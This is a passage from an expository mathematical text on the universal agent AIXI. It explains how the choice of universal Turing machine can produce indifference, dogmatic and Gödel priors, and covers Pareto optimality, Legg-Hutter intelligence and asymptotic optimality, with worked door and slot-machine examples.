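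Enlarging the mixture to the full universal mixture does not help either. Each reward of 0.5 shifts weight away from environments that predicted something else, but two environments that assigned the same probability to the history keep their original ratio of weights. If the program for the rich environment is two bits longer than the one for the empty environment, that ratio is 1 to 4 before the first step and is still 1 to 4 after a million openings of the left door.

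The problem also arises without Bayesian mixtures. Leike proves on-policy convergence for an agent that uses the minimum description length principle, which selects the single environment that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. If description lengths correspond to the weights above, this agent selects the empty environment and keeps it. Its forecasts are perfect even though its model is false, and it is certain that the right door gives no reward. An agent that plans with this model alone has no reason to open the right door, however patient it is.

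A patient Bayes-optimal agent does try things, but whether more time helps depends on how it discounts future reward. With γ = 0.9, a single try takes up only a tenth of the discount weight, and the agent opens the right door whenever it gives the rich environment a probability above 1/11. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 1/101. For any constant γ the threshold is above zero, so an agent that gives the rich environment too low a probability never opens the door, however long it runs. If the effective horizon grows with age, as it does for γₜ = 1/t², a single try gives up a shrinking share of the remaining reward, and the agent eventually opens the right door.

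But that depends on being able to go back. Suppose the right door locks behind the agent, which then receives a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever. Opening it is now worth 0.4 under every discount function, so the agent keeps choosing the left door no matter how long it lives or how far ahead it plans. To learn more, it would have to take an action it expects to be worse, as agents with a separate drive to explore do. Leike notes that agents that seek only knowledge, and have no reward to give up, do learn the value of policies they don't follow.

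## How the prior can decide what AIXI does

Whether the agent with the two doors ever opens the right one depends on the weights it starts with. AIXI gets its weights from the lengths of programs on a universal Turing machine, so the choice of machine determines the weights. In 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that this choice can determine almost everything AIXI does, though Hutter had originally considered it a minor detail.

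Their proof relies on a mixture being universal if it gives every environment in the class a positive weight, however small. Multiplying all the weights of a universal mixture ξ by 0.01 and giving the remaining 0.99 to a single environment from the class therefore produces another universal mixture. A machine with such a prior first reads a few bits of its program. For most settings of these bits, it behaves like the favoured environment. For the others, it runs the rest of the program on the original machine.

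### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter first consider an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m steps, meaning that all discount weights after step m are zero. Their machine U′ treats the first m bits of every program as a key. If bit k of the key is 1, U′ swaps the agent's action at step k for the other action. If the bit is 0, the action stays the same. U′ then runs the rest of the program on an ordinary universal machine U, with the resulting actions as input. U′ is universal because, with a key of m zeros, it runs the rest of the program exactly as U would.

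All 2^m keys have the same weight, so the mixture for U′ is

ξ′(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = 2^(−m) Σ ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ s₁…sₘ)

where the sum runs over all 2^m possible strings s of m actions. The agent's own actions do not appear on the right-hand side, because a random key turns any string of actions into a random one. Every policy therefore has the same value under ξ′, and every policy is Bayes-optimal. What AIXI does depends only on the rule for breaking ties.

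The two-door example shows the effect for m = 1. If the key bit is 0, the rich environment gives a reward of 0.5 for the left door and 1 for the right. If the bit is 1, the rewards are swapped. Both cases are equally likely, so each door's expected reward is 0.75. With a longer lifetime, the agent could find out which door gives the higher reward at the first step, but this would not help it at the second step, which has its own key bit.

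Pure prediction involves no actions for the key to scramble, so U′ gives the same forecasts as U. The error bound is weaker, however. Every program on U′ is more than m bits long, so the bound of K(x) wrong guesses no longer rules out a wrong guess at each of the first m steps. Leike and Hutter take this as a sign that the problem has a counterpart in prediction, but for this machine the counterpart weakens only the error bound.

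The indifference prior is fragile because its machine depends on m. An agent that uses the same machine but lives longer than m steps is no longer indifferent.

### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior also works for agents with an unlimited lifetime. It can make AIXI follow any computable policy π, provided that π doesn't do too badly.

Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν. As long as the agent has taken only the actions that π prescribes, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. From the agent's first departure onwards, every reward is 0. A program can check for departures because π is computable, so ν belongs to the class. The new mixture is

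ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Only the ratio of the two coefficients affects the agent's choices.

Now suppose that the agent has followed π throughout a history h. Since ν copies ξ along such a history, ν(h) = ξ(h), and the posterior weight of ν is

½ ν(h) / (½ ν(h) + (ε/2) ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

Its share of the total weight is also 1/(1 + ε) before the first step, and nothing that happens while the agent follows π can change that share. The ordinary mixture ξ has the remaining ε/(1 + ε).

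If the agent keeps following π, its expected value is V(π, ξ, h) under both ν and ξ. If it departs from π, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Therefore, whenever V(π, ξ, h) is above ε, the action π prescribes is the only Bayes-optimal one.

A slot machine has two arms. The left arm pays 0.5 at every pull and the right pays 0.9. Let π be the policy of always pulling the left arm, and let ε be 0.01. Suppose the agent has pulled the left arm often enough that the arm's expected payoff under ξ is 0.5.

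| Next action | Value under ν (weight 0.9901) | Value under ξ (weight 0.0099) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the left arm and stay with it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pull the right arm | 0 | At most 1 | At most 0.0099 |

The agent pulls the left arm. After a million pulls it has earned 400,000 less reward than the right arm would have given, and the weights are still 0.9901 and 0.0099. In the earlier example with two doors, a sufficiently patient agent tried the right door because a single failure would lose it little reward. Patience doesn't help here, because the agent expects that pulling the right arm would lose it all future reward, not just one reward.

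The agent does leave π if π becomes nearly worthless. If the left arm breaks and stops giving reward, the value that ξ assigns to staying falls towards zero. Once it is low enough, even a 1 per cent chance of something better makes the right arm the better choice. The condition V(π, ξ, h) > ε concerns the expected value of π under ξ, but on-policy convergence means that if the true value stays clearly above ε, the expected value eventually does too.

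The original proof requires ξ to be in the class, but Leike gives a version in his thesis that doesn't. He pairs every environment in the class with a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows π and gives no reward after the agent departs from π. The twins together get a share 1 − ε of the weight. That share never changes under π, because an environment and its twin give the same probability to any history π produces. Dogmatic priors therefore also exist for many smaller classes of environments.

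### What AIXI does under a dogmatic prior

For every computable policy π and every ε > 0, there is a universal mixture for which AIXI's initial value is within ε of π's in every environment, even an uncomputable one. To prove this, Leike and Hutter choose k large enough that less than ε of the discount weight lies beyond step k. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, 44 steps are enough. There are only finitely many histories of up to k steps, and the value that ξ assigns to π is positive after each of them, so some positive ε′ is smaller than all of these values. Under the dogmatic prior for π and ε′, AIXI does exactly what π does for the first k steps. Its later actions can change its value by less than ε.

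An agent with a finite lifetime can imitate any policy, even an uncomputable one, because a program can read the policy's actions over that lifetime from a finite table. The indifference prior is a single mixture under which all policies are equally good, whereas dogmatic priors use a separate mixture for each policy, under which any departure from that policy is strictly worse.

Leike and Hutter apply the result to tasks that look easy for a universal agent. One is guessing the bits of a computable sequence for a reward of 1 per correct guess. Let π be a policy that guesses every third bit correctly and the others wrongly. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half right. With γ = 0.9, following π is worth between 0.30 and 0.37, depending on how soon the next correct guess is due, and departing from π is worth less than 0.01.

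The agent's forecasts in this task are excellent, and it correctly learns to expect no reward at two steps out of three. In a sense it even has the information to do better, because if a guess of 0 is sure to earn nothing, the next bit must be 1. But the mixture gives 99 per cent of the weight to an environment in which a guess of 1 would end all reward, so the agent keeps guessing 0.

The result changes if the agent cares only about the next reward. Hutter's proof that such an agent makes finitely many wrong guesses holds for every universal machine, dogmatic or not. When π guesses wrongly, following it earns nothing at the next step, so the agent loses nothing by departing from it. Leike and Hutter describe the agent as too hedonistic to be deterred by the prospect of lasting punishment. An agent that plans further ahead keeps following π because it values the later rewards that π would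 bring.

In a Markov decision process, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI repeating any cycle of states with a positive expected reward. The same holds for other Bayesian agents if their class of environments includes permanent punishments. The best-known exception is an agent whose mixture contains only ergodic Markov decision processes, in which it can always return to any state it has left, and whose effective horizon grows without limit. This agent eventually acts almost optimally under any prior, because its horizon becomes long enough to explore everything again. Both conditions are necessary. Leike points out that a bounded effective horizon makes the agent vulnerable to dogmatic priors even in this class. An ergodic true environment is not enough either, because an agent with the full universal mixture still considers permanent punishment possible.

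### The same prior used for prediction

In the slot-machine example, the ordinary mixture ξ has 1/101 of the weight under the dogmatic prior. Every environment in ξ therefore keeps at least 1/101 of its former weight, and the bound on the total relative entropy between forecasts and truth rises by at most ln 101, or about 4.6. The invariance theorem allows a fixed, one-time increase of this kind.

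Along the histories that π produces, the dogmatic mixture makes the same forecasts as the ordinary one, with no loss of accuracy, because the environment ν copies ξ there. An observer who saw only the agent's forecasts and the percepts that followed could not tell which of the two priors the agent had.

The agent's loss of reward has no such limit. In the slot-machine example, the agent loses 0.4 at every pull, so its total loss eventually exceeds any constant. An invariance theorem for AIXI would have to limit how much changing the universal Turing machine affects how well the agent does, as the theorem for prediction limits how much it affects errors. No such theorem was known, and Leike and Hutter concluded from their constructions that there can't be one.

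The convergence of different priors, which Neth discusses as a defence of Solomonoff prediction, doesn't solve the problem for AIXI either. It requires that both priors be updated on the same data. Two AIXIs with different machines may act differently from the first step and then receive different data. Even if they share a history, it may contain no evidence about the point on which they disagree. The ordinary and dogmatic mixtures make the same predictions about the left arm, but their predictions about the right arm will continue to differ as long as nobody pulls it.

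### The Gödel prior

Because AIXI is uncomputable, Hutter's 2005 book also defines a bounded variant, AIXItl, where t limits the computing time per step and l limits the length of programs. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length in a formal system and collects every program of at most l bits that is proved never to overestimate the value of its own policy. At each step, it runs the collected programs and takes the action of the one that outputs the highest value estimate.

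Leike constructs a universal machine for which this collection stays empty. At step k, the machine runs a k-step search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers. If it finds one, it outputs a claimed value of 2, which is impossible because values never exceed 1. Otherwise it behaves like the ordinary machine U. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the two machines always behave the same way.

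But AIXItl has to prove this. A proof that some program never overstates its value would imply that the search never finds a contradiction, and so that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl verifies no program and has no policy to follow. The same problem arises in other formal systems that cannot prove their own consistency. The mixture is the same as before, but AIXItl fails here because it acts only on what it can prove about the machine, not because of any threat of punishment.

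### Müller's search for a natural machine

The agent behaves sensibly given its beliefs, because it would be right to follow π if departing from it really meant losing all future reward with a probability of 99 per cent. But a universal prior was supposed to suit an agent that knows nothing about its environment, and such an agent has no grounds for that belief. A prior can therefore be universal and still contain a great deal of unfounded information.

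One could object that nobody would choose such a machine except to make this point. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and they suggest that the bad priors could guide the search for a natural one. But ruling out the bad machines in a principled way requires a definition of "natural" that does more than list the machines to exclude.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to define natural machines by looking at how machines imitate each other. The idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate, so random programs should rarely make other machines imitate them. For example, the contrived machine that prints a million coin flips when its program is the single bit 0 needs only one extra bit to imitate an ordinary machine, but an ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate it.

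He turned this into a random walk. A universal machine that has read the first bit of its program is in effect a new machine, whose programs consist of the remaining bits. At least one of the two possible first bits leads to a machine that is also universal. The walk moves to that machine, or to either one with equal probability if both are universal, and then repeats the process. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, that share could serve as the machine's weight in an average of all the machines' priors. This average would no longer depend on an arbitrary choice of machine.

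Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists. He constructed an infinite series of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, …. Mᵢ reads i bits, then turns into an ordinary universal machine if they are all zeros and into Mᵢ₊₁ otherwise. The chance of leaving the series is therefore ½ at M₁, ¼ at M₂, ⅛ at M₃, and so on, and the chance of never leaving it is ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 0.29. A walk that enters the series may never come back, so the long-run share of every machine is zero.

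The method works for some restricted sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to one particular universal machine whenever a certain string of bits appears in its program. The walk then keeps returning to that machine, and stable shares exist. But the shares depend on which string and which machine are chosen, and those choices are also arbitrary.

Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. If the method works for a set of machines, it works equally well for the set we get by renaming all their outputs with a fixed computable rule that gives different strings different names. The renaming exchanges the probabilities of the strings accordingly. The mathematics of imitation gives no reason to prefer one set of names over the other. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into this ambiguity.

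None of this makes a dogmatic prior likely in practice. Someone who took an ordinary programming language and added a way to read the agent's actions would have no particular reason to expect 99 per cent of the prior's weight to fall on one punishing environment. But no theorem supports this judgement about ordinary languages, whereas the results about prediction hold for every universal machine. Even with a natural machine, AIXI would not be optimal in every environment, because in some environments it stops exploring too soon under any universal prior.

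### Short compilers in both directions

A more precise proposal is to fix a reference machine U and to accept another machine U′ only if each can run the other's programs with few extra bits. Hutter's book suggests this for one direction, from U′ to U, and Leike and Hutter consider requiring it for both. A program that lets one machine run another's programs is a compiler, and its length limits how much the two priors can differ. Leike gives the following upper bounds for the compilers of his three bad priors, leaving out additive constants:

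| Prior | Extra bits to run U′ on U | Extra bits to run U on U′ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) | 0 |

With any reasonable limit, the requirement would exclude the indifference prior. For an agent that lives a million steps, the construction needs a million extra bits in one direction.

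Limiting compiler length does much less against the dogmatic prior. Running U on U′ takes only 7 extra bits for ε = 0.01, and 20 for ε equal to one in a million. For the agent at the slot machine, ε = 0.25 is small enough, and that takes only 2 bits. Departing from π is then worth at most 0.2, so the agent stays with an arm that yields 0.5. The number of bits needed to run U′ on U depends mainly on the complexity of π, and "always pull the left arm" is a very short program. A limit on compiler length therefore excludes priors that enforce complicated policies, but not those that enforce simple ones.

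The Gödel prior passes in one direction at no cost at all, and the axioms of Peano arithmetic have a short description.

The requirement also assumes a good reference machine. If U has a dogmatic prior, U still meets the requirement perfectly, and other dogmatic machines also have short compilers to and from U. Leike and Hutter therefore conclude that the proposal only shifts the problem to the choice of U.

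### Training the agent before it takes control

One could correct a bad prior with data instead of looking for a better one. During a learning phase, a person or a fixed program would choose the actions while the agent only updated its weights. Afterwards, the agent would choose the actions itself.

This works immediately for the slot machine. After a departure from π, the environment ν gives probability zero to any reward other than 0, so a single pull of the right arm, which gives a reward of 0.9, reduces the weight of ν to zero. The agent is left with the ordinary mixture ξ and acts as if it had never had a dogmatic prior.

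However, the theorem allows π to be any computable policy, including one that agrees with the training. Suppose the trainer alternates between the two arms for 1,000 pulls. Let π be the policy that does the same for 1,000 pulls and then pulls the left arm for ever. Under the dogmatic prior for this π, the whole learning phase is consistent with ν, whose weight remains at 0.9901. By the end of training, the agent has seen the right arm give a reward of 0.9 five hundred times. It still chooses the left arm because it expects that a single pull of the right arm would now end all reward. Describing this policy takes only slightly more bits than describing "always pull the left arm", since the number 1,000 has a short description.

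So for every learning phase there is a universal prior whose harmful effect outlasts it. The order of choice matters, as it does for prediction. If we fix the machine before choosing the length of the learning phase, more training does reduce this particular danger. The prior weights of all environments add up to at most 1, so the total weight of those in which the punishments begin only after step T shrinks as T grows. In a deterministic world the true environment keeps its full prior weight, so after a long enough learning phase it has far more weight than all the environments with later punishments combined.

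But punishments can depend on things other than time. An environment may give no further reward after fifty pulls of the right arm in a row, and a trainer who only alternates between the arms never tests this. Some actions are also impossible to test safely. If a door locks behind the agent, the trainer can find out what is on the other side only by giving up everything on this side. The agent's belief about such a door can persist through any amount of training that leaves the door shut, and the agent may act on that belief as soon as it takes control.

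It is also hard to know when to stop exploring. Leike considers an agent that explores for t steps in whatever way it expects to be most informative and then switches to the Bayes-optimal policy. With enough of this exploration, the mixture's estimates become accurate for every policy, including those the agent hasn't followed, so switching late enough would leave the agent close to the best possible value. But checking whether it has explored enough requires comparing its value with the best value in the true environment. The agent can't do this because it doesn't know the true environment, and neither can a trainer who doesn't know it.

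## Pareto optimality and Legg-Hutter intelligence as tests of an agent

To call a prior bad, or one agent better than another, we need a standard that some agents fail. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy. He and Shane Legg later defined a measure of intelligence on which AIXI gets the highest possible score only if the measure uses the same prior as AIXI.

### Pareto optimality

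No agent can have the highest value in every environment. Hutter observed that a policy tailored to the true environment μ will outperform AIXI in μ, though it will probably do worse elsewhere. He therefore used a weaker criterion, Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy has at least the same value in all of them and a higher value in at least one. Value here is measured before the agent has acted.

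In a small class, Pareto optimality excludes some policies. Suppose the class contains only the rich and empty environments from the two-door example. Always opening the right door is not Pareto optimal, because opening it once and then choosing whichever door gives more reward does equally well in the rich environment and better in the empty one. Always opening the left door is Pareto optimal, because any policy that tries the right door does worse in the empty environment.

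Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal in the class of environments its mixture ξ covers. Suppose another policy did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. A policy's value under ξ is the weighted average of its values in the environments, and all the weights are positive, so the other policy would have a higher value under ξ than AIXI. This is impossible because AIXI has the highest value under ξ by definition. Hutter called Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal, but did not claim it was sufficient.

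### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter showed that the condition excludes nothing in the class of all computable environments. Take any policy π, and suppose that a rival does at least as well everywhere and better in some environment. The two policies must then act differently after some history that both can produce. Let h be the first such history, with k − 1 steps, and consider an environment that works as follows:

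- For the first k − 1 steps, it produces the percepts in h, whatever the agent does.
- If the agent's action at step k is the one π takes after h, every reward from then on is 1.
- If the agent takes any other action at step k, every reward from then on is 0.

Both policies pass through h and collect the same rewards up to that point. After that, π receives the maximum reward and the rival receives nothing, so π's value is higher by Γₖ/Γ₁, the share of the discount weight that remains at step k. This share is positive, since otherwise the rival could not have gained anything by acting differently. The rival therefore does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

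The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs only a finite list of percepts and a single action. Leike and Hutter call such environments the policy's "buddies".

In the two-door example, the policy that always opens the right door and its rival first choose different doors after the right door has given no reward once. The buddy environment gives 0 at the first step, then 1 forever if the agent opens the right door again or 0 forever if it opens the left. With γ = 0.9, always opening the right door has value 0.9 in this environment, and the rival policy has value 0. The environment has four states, which are the first step, the choice, and the two possible endings. A buddy environment can always be built with finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is already trivial in the class of finite-state environments whose state the agent cannot fully observe. Leike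 extended the proof to policies that randomize, using a buddy environment that rewards an action π takes with a higher probability than its rival does.

For an agent with a finite lifetime, the result also follows from Hutter's theorem. For any deterministic policy, some dogmatic prior makes it the only Bayes-optimal policy along the histories it produces. Hutter's proof works for every prior with positive weights, so it applies to all these policies, including one that collects as little reward as possible.

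### Weighing gains against losses

Hutter also proved a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality, which takes into account how much a policy gains or loses in each environment. A policy π has this property if

Σ w(ν) · (V(π, ν) − V(π′, ν)) ≥ 0

for every other policy π′, where the sum runs over all environments ν in the class and w(ν) is the prior weight of ν. Another policy may do better than π in some environments, but its weighted losses elsewhere are at least as large as its weighted gains.

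When the rich environment has a weight of 0.2 and the empty one 0.8, the Bayes-optimal agent tries the right door first. Always opening the left door instead would gain 0.05 in the empty environment and lose 0.5 in the rich one, so the weighted loss of 0.1 would exceed the weighted gain of 0.04. If the values in each environment stay the same but the weights change to 1/17 for the rich environment and 16/17 for the empty one, the weighted gain is 0.047 and the weighted loss is 0.029, so always opening the left door is the better policy.

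### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), turned this kind of weighted average into a definition of intelligence. They started from an informal definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they had distilled from some 70 definitions by psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers. The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

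with the sum running over all computable environments. Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter wanted the measure to reward agents, on average, for using Occam's razor.

Legg-Hutter intelligence ranks some simple agents as one would expect. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one environment, and its relative complexity gives it little weight. An agent that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. An agent that remembers more of its history scores higher still, and one that also looks a step further ahead generally improves on that.

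AIXI has the highest score. By the rule for averages, Υ(π) is the value of π under the universal mixture ξ at the outset, so the policy with the highest value under ξ has the highest score. Balanced Pareto optimality is the same condition, since the inequality above means that no policy has a higher weighted average value than π. Maximal intelligence, balanced Pareto optimality and Bayes-optimality at the outset are therefore the same property, and AIXI has it by construction. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter state that they derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) likewise states that AIXI has the top score by definition.

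The score is not a practical test, because K is not computable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness call it a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter compare it to the definition of a random sequence, which is useful even though no finite set of tests can establish that a sequence is random.

### How the score depends on the prior

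Leike and Hutter use a slightly different version of the measure, with discounted rewards and the larger class of environments in AIXI's mixture ξ. They index Υ by the mixture because the score depends on it. Scores lie strictly between 0 and 1 because the class contains an environment where every reward is 1 ("heaven") and one where every reward is 0 ("hell"). An agent that minimizes expected reward under ξ gets the lowest possible score. This is as hard as getting the highest, because replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other.

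Suppose the first action in an environment leads either to heaven, where reward is always maximal, or to hell, where it is always minimal. Action 0 leads to heaven and action 1 to hell. A mixture that gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and an ordinary universal mixture the remaining 0.001 is still universal. Under this mixture, a policy that starts with action 0 scores above 0.999 and one that starts with action 1 scores below 0.001, however they perform in all other environments. No deterministic policy scores in between, but, as Leike points out, a policy that randomizes can. One that chooses its first action by tossing a fair coin scores about 0.5.

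Leike and Hutter draw three conclusions about the measure.

An AIXI with a different prior can score close to the minimum Legg-Hutter intelligence. For any mixture ξ used in the measure and any margin ε > 0, some computable policy scores within ε/2 of the minimum, because a program can store the reward minimizer's actions for the first k steps in a table. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, 51 steps are enough. A dogmatic prior for this policy then gives an AIXI whose value is within ε/2 of the policy's value in every environment. Their weighted averages therefore also differ by at most ε/2, so this AIXI scores within ε of the minimum.

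A given AIXI can have a Legg-Hutter intelligence close to 0 while other policies score close to 1. Suppose AIXI's first action is a, and the measure gives a weight of 1 − ε to an environment where a leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most ε, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε. The proof depends only on AIXI's first action, so it applies to any deterministic policy.

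**Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum.** If the measure uses a dogmatic prior for π, an AIXI that imitates π gets the highest score, so π scores within ε of the maximum. A prior that heavily weights an environment where π's first action leads to heaven has the same effect, even if π is uncomputable, but then every other policy with that first action also scores close to the maximum.

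However, Deep Blue is more intelligent than the table-keeping agent under a machine that gives 99 per cent of the weight to chess against a fixed opponent.

Legg and Hutter did not expect the choice of universal machine to matter much. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter paper on the same measure, uses one fixed machine because another choice would change K by at most a constant. *Universal Intelligence* adds that this constant is small for reasonable machines. But adding a constant to K multiplies the weights by a constant factor. In the heaven-or-hell example, each environment in the ordinary mixture keeps a thousandth of its former weight, which corresponds to only about ten extra bits. Ten extra bits cause at most ten more wrong guesses when predicting a deterministic sequence, but they can move an agent from one end of the intelligence scale to the other.

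Legg and Hutter took care to avoid free parameters. They rejected a fixed discount rate because they wanted one definition of machine intelligence, not a range of them, and instead required the total reward in each environment to be at most 1. The choice of universal Turing machine is awkward for this aim because it is also a free parameter.

Leike and Hutter find it natural to choose a "symmetric" prior, for which they cite Legg and Veness, so that a policy acting at random scores ½. This fixes the random policy's score on the scale but not the order of the other policies. One way to make a prior symmetric is to give each environment the same weight as a twin in which every reward r becomes 1 − r. Take an environment in which the first reward is always 1, and then action 0 leads to heaven and action 1 to hell. In its twin the first reward is always 0, and then action 0 leads to hell and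 action 1 to heaven. Suppose that together they have nearly all the weight. With γ = 0.9, an agent that takes action 0 after a reward of 1 and action 1 after a reward of 0 scores about 0.95, while an agent that does the opposite scores about 0.05. Exchanging heaven and hell in both environments keeps the prior symmetric and reverses the order of the two agents.

The convergence of priors that Neth discusses does not help either, because priors converge only with data, and the intelligence score is the agent's value before the first percept.

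### The subjectivist reply

A Bayesian may not find this troubling. Hutter (2002) interprets the weights as degrees of belief, which makes it natural to follow the policy with the highest value under the mixture. On this view, an agent should do what is best according to its own beliefs, and nobody should expect it to do well by the standards of someone with different beliefs. If an AIXI scores badly under another prior, this means only that the agent and the examiner disagree about which environments are likely.

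An example in *Universal Intelligence* supports this view. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note after answering "yes" and loses it after answering "no". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will have settled on "yes". But the questioner will shoot a player who says "yes" to that note, so only a player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing the action that can be expected to succeed, whether or not it does.

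This seems right as an account of what an agent should do given its beliefs, but it also removes the reason for calling AIXI the most intelligent agent. Each AIXI is the best by its own prior, and by Leike and Hutter's third result any computable policy is nearly the best by some universal prior. The ranking of agents therefore depends on the choice of universal machine. Two examiners with different machines can rank the same two agents in opposite orders, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either ranking.

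The player in the banknote example is also better placed than an AIXI with a dogmatic prior. The player has tried both answers and has twelve rounds of evidence for "yes", while the AIXI may never have tried the action it avoids. Legg and Hutter say that an agent with insufficient experience must rely on good prior assumptions such as Occam's razor, but which assumptions the razor favours depends on the machine used to measure simplicity.

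Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. In his thesis, Leike adds that this seriously challenges Hutter's expectation that AIXI would be universally optimal, because AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both nontrivial and independent of the prior. This conclusion applies to the class of all computable environments, not to narrower classes such as ergodic Markov decision processes.

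### Eight criteria of optimality

Leike's thesis goes through eight possible meanings of "optimal" for an agent that does not know its environment.

| Criterion | What it requires | Leike's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal reward | A reward of 1 at every step | Impossible if no action gives a reward of 1 |
| Optimality in the true environment | The highest possible value in μ after every history | The agent would have to know μ in advance |
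| Pareto optimality | No other policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy has it |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | The highest weighted average value | Depends on the prior |
| Bayes-optimality | The highest value under a mixture after every history | Depends on the prior |
| Probably approximately correct | From some specified time on, a value within ε of the best, with probability above 1 − δ | Probably unattainable in so large a class |
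| Asymptotic optimality | The gap to the best possible value goes to zero | Attainable and independent of the prior |
| Sublinear regret | The average reward lost per step, compared with the best policy in hindsight, goes to zero | Impossible in general, because some mistakes are irreversible |

He keeps only asymptotic optimality, which compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current history onwards. It must hold in every environment in the class, so it does not depend on how the environments are weighted. Only some agents achieve it, so it is not trivial either.

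Leike nevertheless has reservations about asymptotic optimality, because an agent can be arbitrarily lazy for any finite number of steps and still satisfy it. This fits badly with discounting. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry nearly all the weight at the outset, but asymptotic optimality places no requirement on them. Leike would prefer a guarantee for finite times, such as a bound on how long the agent takes to come close to the best value, but he considers that impossible in a class this general without further assumptions. He leaves open what a good criterion would be.

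## Why Bayes-optimal agents stop exploring too soon

Asymptotic optimality is a lenient standard because it allows an agent any finite amount of time to learn, but AIXI still fails to meet it. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau (2010) proved that AIXI can remain suboptimal, contrary to Hutter's conjecture. He extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any static prior, which is one that the agent sets at the start and updates only by Bayes's rule.

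### Three forms of asymptotic optimality

Write V*(μ, h) for the highest value that any policy can reach in the environment μ after the history h. At step t, the gap between this and the value of the agent's policy π is

Δₜ = V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h)

where h is the history that π and μ have in fact produced so far. A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if the gap goes to zero in every one of them. Since the history may be random, "goes to zero" can mean several things.

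| Form | Condition, for every μ in the class |
|---|---|
| Strong | Δₜ → 0 with probability 1 |
| In mean | E(Δₜ) → 0 |
| Weak | (Δ₁ + … + Δₜ)/t → 0 with probability 1 |

The strong form implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other, because they allow different kinds of mistake. Suppose an agent in the rich environment opens the right door except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on, where it opens the left. With γ = 0.9, its gap is at least 0.05 at each of those steps, so the expected gap doesn't go to zero. But only 20 of the first million steps are mistakes, and the average gap goes to zero. This agent is weakly optimal in that environment but not optimal in mean.

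In an example of the reverse case, time consists of stretches, each twice as long as the one before. The agent opens the wrong door throughout the nth stretch with probability 1/n, independently of the other stretches. The chance of a mistake at step t goes to zero, so the expected gap does too. But because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … is infinite, there are infinitely many bad stretches with probability 1. At the end of each one, about half of the agent's steps so far have been mistakes, so the average gap keeps returning to about 0.25.

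All three forms measure only future performance. An agent that has permanently lost access to all reward has a gap of zero, since no policy could do better from its current position.

### A door that starts to pay later

A variant of the two doors shows why a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring. The left door always gives a reward of 0.5. The right door gives either 0 forever, or 0 before some step k and 1 from then on. An agent with γ = 0.9 assigns a weight of 1/2 to the door never giving a reward and 1/(2k(k + 1)) to each starting step k (1/4 for step 1, 1/12 for step 2, 1/24 for step 3, and so on), so the weights add up to 1.

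As long as the right door gives no reward, the Bayes-optimal agent opens it at steps 2, 8 and 107 and then never again. Each failure shows that the door had not started giving reward by that step. After a failure at step s, the probability that it has since started stays below 1/(s + 2), however long the agent waits. With γ = 0.9, trying the door is worthwhile only when this probability exceeds 1/11. After the failure at step 8 the bound is 1/10, so another try becomes worthwhile if the agent waits long enough. After the failure at step 107 the bound is 1/109, so another try is never worthwhile.

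If the door starts giving reward at step 1,000, the agent never finds out. From then on, the best policy has a value of 1 and the agent has a value of 0.5, even though its forecasts remain perfect.

Other weights would change when the agent explores, but it would still eventually stop. There are infinitely many possible starting steps and their weights must have a finite sum, so the total weight of the steps after s goes to zero as s grows. Eventually that total is too small to justify another try. A universal prior spreads the weights unevenly (2^1000 has a short description and gets far more weight than most smaller numbers), but their sum is still finite.

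The example depends on γ being constant, so that each try always sacrifices a tenth of the discount weight. If the effective horizon grows with age, one step accounts for a shrinking share of that weight, and the agent keeps trying this door forever. A general theorem needs an environment in which exploring sacrifices a large share of the discount weight at every age.

### Orseau's theorem

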